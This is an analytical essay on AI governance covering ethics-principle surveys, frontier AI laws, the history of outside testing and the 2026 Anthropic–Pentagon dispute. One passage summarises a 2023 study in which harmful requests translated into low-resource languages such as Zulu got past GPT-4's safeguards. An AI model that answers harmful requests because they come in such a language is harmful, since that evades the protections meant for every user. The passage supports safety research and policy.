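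Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of the charge against safety policies themselves. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf argues that Anthropic's policy focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and paid too little attention to harm from existing products, such as chatbot errors. On this view, the company used a "veneer of safety" as marketing. A company can talk about extinction without fixing a product it already sells, but the intrusions of 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distant worry.

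In 2018 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger joined the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, where his task was to help draft red lines. He proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. In his April 2019 article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he reported that industry representatives had insisted on removing the term "red lines", and that the final document contained only "critical concerns". He has since signed the statement against Anthropic.

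The AI Act complicates his account because it bans social scoring. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that ignore it face fines. Industry had kept this red line out of a voluntary text, but elected politicians had the final vote on the law, and industry could not stop them from including it. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, because it exempts military uses.

One way to recognise washing is to ask what a company gave up. Anthropic risked a large contract over surveillance and weapons, which is hard to explain as public relations alone. Welcoming the Dumfries House Principles did not require a company to give up anything. Paying data workers a living wage would cost money, and it is the part of the Partnership on AI's guidance that later codes left out.

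Companies' safety frameworks grew out of METR's 2023 proposal, the clearest case of civil society changing what developers do. METR had no famous signatories, but it offered companies something they could use. Companies have since rewritten their frameworks to suit themselves, but California's law and the EU code now both call for developers to have such a framework.

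## Where the communities agree and where they part

Companies, California's legislators and the EU now all expect a frontier developer to have a safety framework, but they agree much less on what it should contain. Years earlier, researchers comparing sets of ethical principles for AI also found that the same headings often had different meanings.

### The surveys of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines by searching the web and following citations. They read documents in five European languages, sorted the contents under eleven headings and counted how many documents mentioned each. No heading appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half.

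For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center picked 36 prominent documents and found eight themes in them. These themes overlap with the five most common headings in the earlier survey.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
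| Safety, or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The difference on privacy probably comes from which documents each team chose and how it counted, since the two samples date from much the same years. *Worldwide AI ethics* by Corrêa and colleagues (2023), a larger survey of 200 documents, found at least 17 principles, and much the same themes were the most common.

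Jobin and colleagues focused more on the disagreements. Some documents treated transparency as a duty to explain decisions to the people affected, others as a duty to give auditors access. Some assigned responsibility to the developers and others to the whole industry, and a few even discussed holding the AI itself accountable.

Fairness is the clearest case, because its definitions can conflict mathematically. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two towns, and 80 would repay in Northtown and 50 in Southtown. The bank wants the model to work equally well in both places, so it tunes the model to meet two targets in each town: the model approves 90% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay.

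In Northtown the model then approves 72 good borrowers and 8 bad ones, and in Southtown 45 good and 5 bad. But Northtown has only 20 bad borrowers and Southtown has 50, so a bad borrower is four times as likely to get a loan in Northtown (40% against 10%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect model cannot equalise all three rates when the groups' repayment rates differ. Two banks could therefore both promise fairness but equalise different rates, and each would have good grounds for calling the other unfair.

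### Whether principles can do the job

AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics. In the 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that those principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient first. An engineer's employer has customers and shareholders, whose interests may conflict with the public's.
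- Medicine has a long professional history, which has given doctors detailed norms of good practice.
- Doctors have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, for example through ethics committees.
- A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise.

Mittelstadt warned against celebrating the consensus the surveys had found, because it hid political disagreements that someone would still have to settle. Among other measures, he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

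The best reply I know of to this criticism is Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). Seger accepts that principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of the people who build AI.

The 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees about surveillance and autonomous weapons somewhat supports this reply, since no law required the signatories to care. But culture helps only while employees have leverage, and a company can replace a reluctant engineer more easily as AI writes more of its code.

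Mittelstadt's fourth gap has also narrowed for frontier developers, since the AI Act and SB 53 penalize some of their failures. The third has narrowed less. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists practical aids alongside the guidelines, including British guidance on auditing AI and an Irish "ethics canvas", but the existence of these tools doesn't show that they work. As for the first gap, Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but normally only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so.

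### Nine texts on frontier AI

CSIS compared nine frontier AI documents dating up to June 2026, much as the surveys did for ethics. They are six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for the same four things: a written safety framework, publication of at least a redacted version, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures. CSIS found that omission surprising because stolen weights would hurt a developer as much as anybody.

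The sample is too narrow to support CSIS's description of this as an emerging global baseline. It includes no Chinese texts, and six of its nine texts come from American states that borrowed from one another.

The nine texts are also linked in other ways. CSIS describes them as developing together between 2023 and 2025, among the same small group of people, and rejects the idea that Europe exported its model. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and began work on the EU code soon after the bill's veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the California report. The same few developers lobbied everywhere, and some of the campaign groups involved had the same funders. Agreement among the nine texts is therefore weaker evidence that the measures work than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

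The consensus also grew because legislators dropped or left out stricter requirements, and what remains is mostly what the leading developers were already doing. New York's first draft would have barred the release of models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that provision. No later state law adopted SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Few of the texts require a company to name a senior person to oversee its framework, and CSIS suspects that legislators were reluctant to create personal accountability.

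### Who is covered, and what counts as a catastrophe

The agreement ends at scope. Massachusetts and Michigan appear in the table as bills, and the other rows are law.

| Text | Models covered | Harm that counts | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Basic duties from 10^23 FLOP; safety duties from 10^25, or by designation | A death or serious injury; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
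| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | As California | As California | As California |
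| Michigan H.B. 4668 | More than $5 million of computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's models in 12 months | 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage | The developer decides |

Illinois counts the same harms as California and has the same deadlines.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters (the numbers it learns) times the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer must meet the full safety duties in Europe but none of SB 53's duties in California. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's compute threshold.

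Few people outside the companies can do this calculation reliably, because developers seldom publish the inputs. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimates that put three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. CSIS infers that only those two companies would fall under California's rules. Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies looks more realistic, since Epoch can count only the models it has enough information about.

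A fixed threshold also misses small models that learn from large ones. DeepSeek's R1, which supposedly cost about $6 million, worried legislators enough that an early version of the RAISE Act had a special rule for models trained on another model's output. They dropped the rule, perhaps because the next efficient model might use a different technique. California considered letting its attorney general propose that the legislature cover smaller developers, but dropped that too. So Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 for ignoring small but dangerous models, signed a law with the same gap. In Europe, the AI Office can designate such a model even if it falls below the threshold.

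The third column slightly overstates the difference between the EU and American texts. CSIS compares the EU's definition of a serious incident, which triggers a report, with the American definitions of catastrophic risk, which mainly determine what a company has to assess. SB 53's threshold for reporting is lower than its threshold for catastrophe, and a single injury can be enough in some cases. The difference is still large. All the American texts cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

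### One demand through every text

Nothing shows the bargaining better than testing by outsiders, which people have promised, required, deleted and restored in the space of three years.

| Date | Text | What became of outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First White House pledge | Companies promise it |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any |
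| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Required as an audit, then vetoed with the rest of the bill |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Required, with two exceptions |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Added in July, removed before the final vote; companies disclose whether they used it |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | In the first version, removed from the last; disclosure only |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Required |
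| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies promise an auditor |

The EU code's exceptions apply when a model is similar to one already known to be safe, or when the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies could abuse the second exception, though in a field this small they may often be unable to find any.

Most of the support for outside evaluation came from researchers. Bengio said companies should not "grade their own homework", and the California report recommended outside evaluation. Companies opposed it. In Europe they argued that the code went beyond the Act, and in New York, according to CSIS, they fought it fiercely. Some of their reasons were respectable. An evaluator needs deep access to a secret product, usually in the last hectic weeks before a launch, and there are few good evaluators.

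Illinois's law also puts duties on evaluators, who must report a developer's non-compliance and can face penalties themselves. CSIS fears that this will deter independent researchers. A university group with three staff might well choose to publish papers instead of taking on evaluations.

By the summer of 2026 some developers had changed sides. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law includes a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models from five companies by agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found two weaknesses in the proposal. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. Larkspur, the invented developer with the skipped trial, could avoid evaluation by submitting its model when CAISI was too busy to meet the deadline.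 The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute also doubts the plan to build a market of private assessors from nothing. It thinks government evaluators might do the work faster, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

"Outside testing" now means at least four things: attacks on a model by experts the company invites, independent measurement of dangerous capabilities, audits of whether the company followed its own procedures, and testing by a government laboratory. A company can publicly support one of these while lobbying against another, so it can be true both that it supports outside testing and that it opposes it.

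### Human rights and catastrophes

The deepest division is between people who start from human rights and people who start from catastrophic risk. Fjeld and colleagues found that 64% of the 36 documents they studied mentioned human rights, but only five used them as a framework. American state laws on frontier AI barely address human rights.

A compute threshold favors one side of this argument, whether or not its drafters intended it to. Software that wrongly rejects women for jobs may take only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train, so frontier laws that use this threshold would not cover it. The casualty thresholds have the same effect. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves, each in a separate conversation, the harm would not meet a threshold of more than 50 victims in a single incident.

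Human rights law has the opposite weakness. It works best when someone who has been wronged can ask a court for a remedy, which is little use against a pandemic. The Council of Europe's convention also largely exempts research and development, the stage when a developer would be testing for biological risks.

The two approaches are compatible in principle, and several states have tried to pass one law on discrimination and another on catastrophes. But they compete for legislators' time and for companies' safety staff. The EU code resolved this competition by ranking fundamental rights below its four compulsory risks. Rights groups lost that argument, though they gained more from the code than from any American frontier law.

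### Who was missing

Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from African or South American countries, except through international organisations, though they may have missed a few because of the languages they chose. Seven years later, CSIS called the voices of the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the drafting of frontier rules but did not discuss the reasons.

One reason is that legislators regulate the companies they can reach, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code, and its reporting scheme admits organisations only from certain countries. UNESCO and the UN include everyone but have no power over developers. Countries without a frontier laboratory may also have other priorities. The international AI summit became the "AI Impact Summit" when India hosted it in 2026. CSIS counts the new name as one sign that safety had become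 less of a priority, but a government that mainly wants access to the technology could fairly see the change as an improvement.

The absence has practical consequences. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 gave useful answers to 79% of them, against under 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have since worked on the problem, but SB 53 still only requires them to publish which languages a model supports. A drafter from Johannesburg would probably have asked whether developers should also have to test the safeguards in each language.

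### What companies and campaigners ask of legislators

Anthropic's 2025 proposal, one of the two lightest texts in the CSIS comparison, was mainly about transparency. Its chief executive, Amodei, now asks for much more. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, portrays legislatures as slow to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the essay calls for compulsory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days after that report, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models.

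In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei added evaluators who work inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

Campaigners and Amodei want several of the same things, including outside testing and somebody with the power to block a system. They differ on when to use that power. Under Amodei's plan, a company builds the model, or starts to, and whether it is blocked depends on the test results. The organisers of the call for red lines want governments to ban some systems in advance, by treaty. Many of Anthropic's critics would also welcome a general pause, which Amodei opposes. Campaigners who care most about discrimination or data workers' pay get little from a list of four catastrophic risks, although Anthropic has proposed separate measures for people who lose work to AI, such as wage insurance.

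Critics also question motive. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", and safety campaigners have made a similar charge from the other side of the debate. Compulsory testing does cost a small rival relatively more than it costs Anthropic. But it would also give officials control over Anthropic's own launches, and pure self-interest does not easily explain lobbying for that. The leaked draft bill is better evidence for the sceptics, because a text that a company gives to congressional staff matters more than an essay by its chief executive.

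### When a company's norm met the Pentagon

In all these cases, someone wants a developer to accept a limit. But in 2026 the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) punished a developer for refusing to drop two limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

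In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and on letting Claude choose whom to kill. Amodei's reasons were partly technical, since the company did not think Claude was reliable enough to make that choice. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate, so requiring uses to be lawful would not restrict them much.

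On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

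Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes and each leads to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against the company's speech and gave it no chance to respond first | The department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations |
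| Position at last report | Government's appeal open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing open in November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's threats contradicted each other because they treated the company as both a saboteur and essential to national security. Officials had also kept negotiating after the ban, and one wrote that "we are very close here".

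The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the department. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her reading, the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

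Judge Lin's decision set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the first statute, along with the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, insisted that the company was still designated despite the ruling. He was right, because the designation under the second statute still stood.

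Neither case is over. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier, temporary order as still open in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, which the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

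Apart from the insults, the government has a serious argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. Elected governments should decide how an army fights, and Amodei himself accepted that private companies do not make military decisions. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly in the contract and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore a supplier with conditions, and the department was free to turn it down.

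CCIA, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials of both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If the ruling stands, a developer that writes a limit on use into a defence contract could be designated a supply chain risk as well as lose the contract.

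Government procurement can therefore remove a guardrail as well as impose one. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other suppliers as well as Anthropic. By September the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, so even if Anthropic wins both cases, its two limits will bind the military only where the military still uses Claude.
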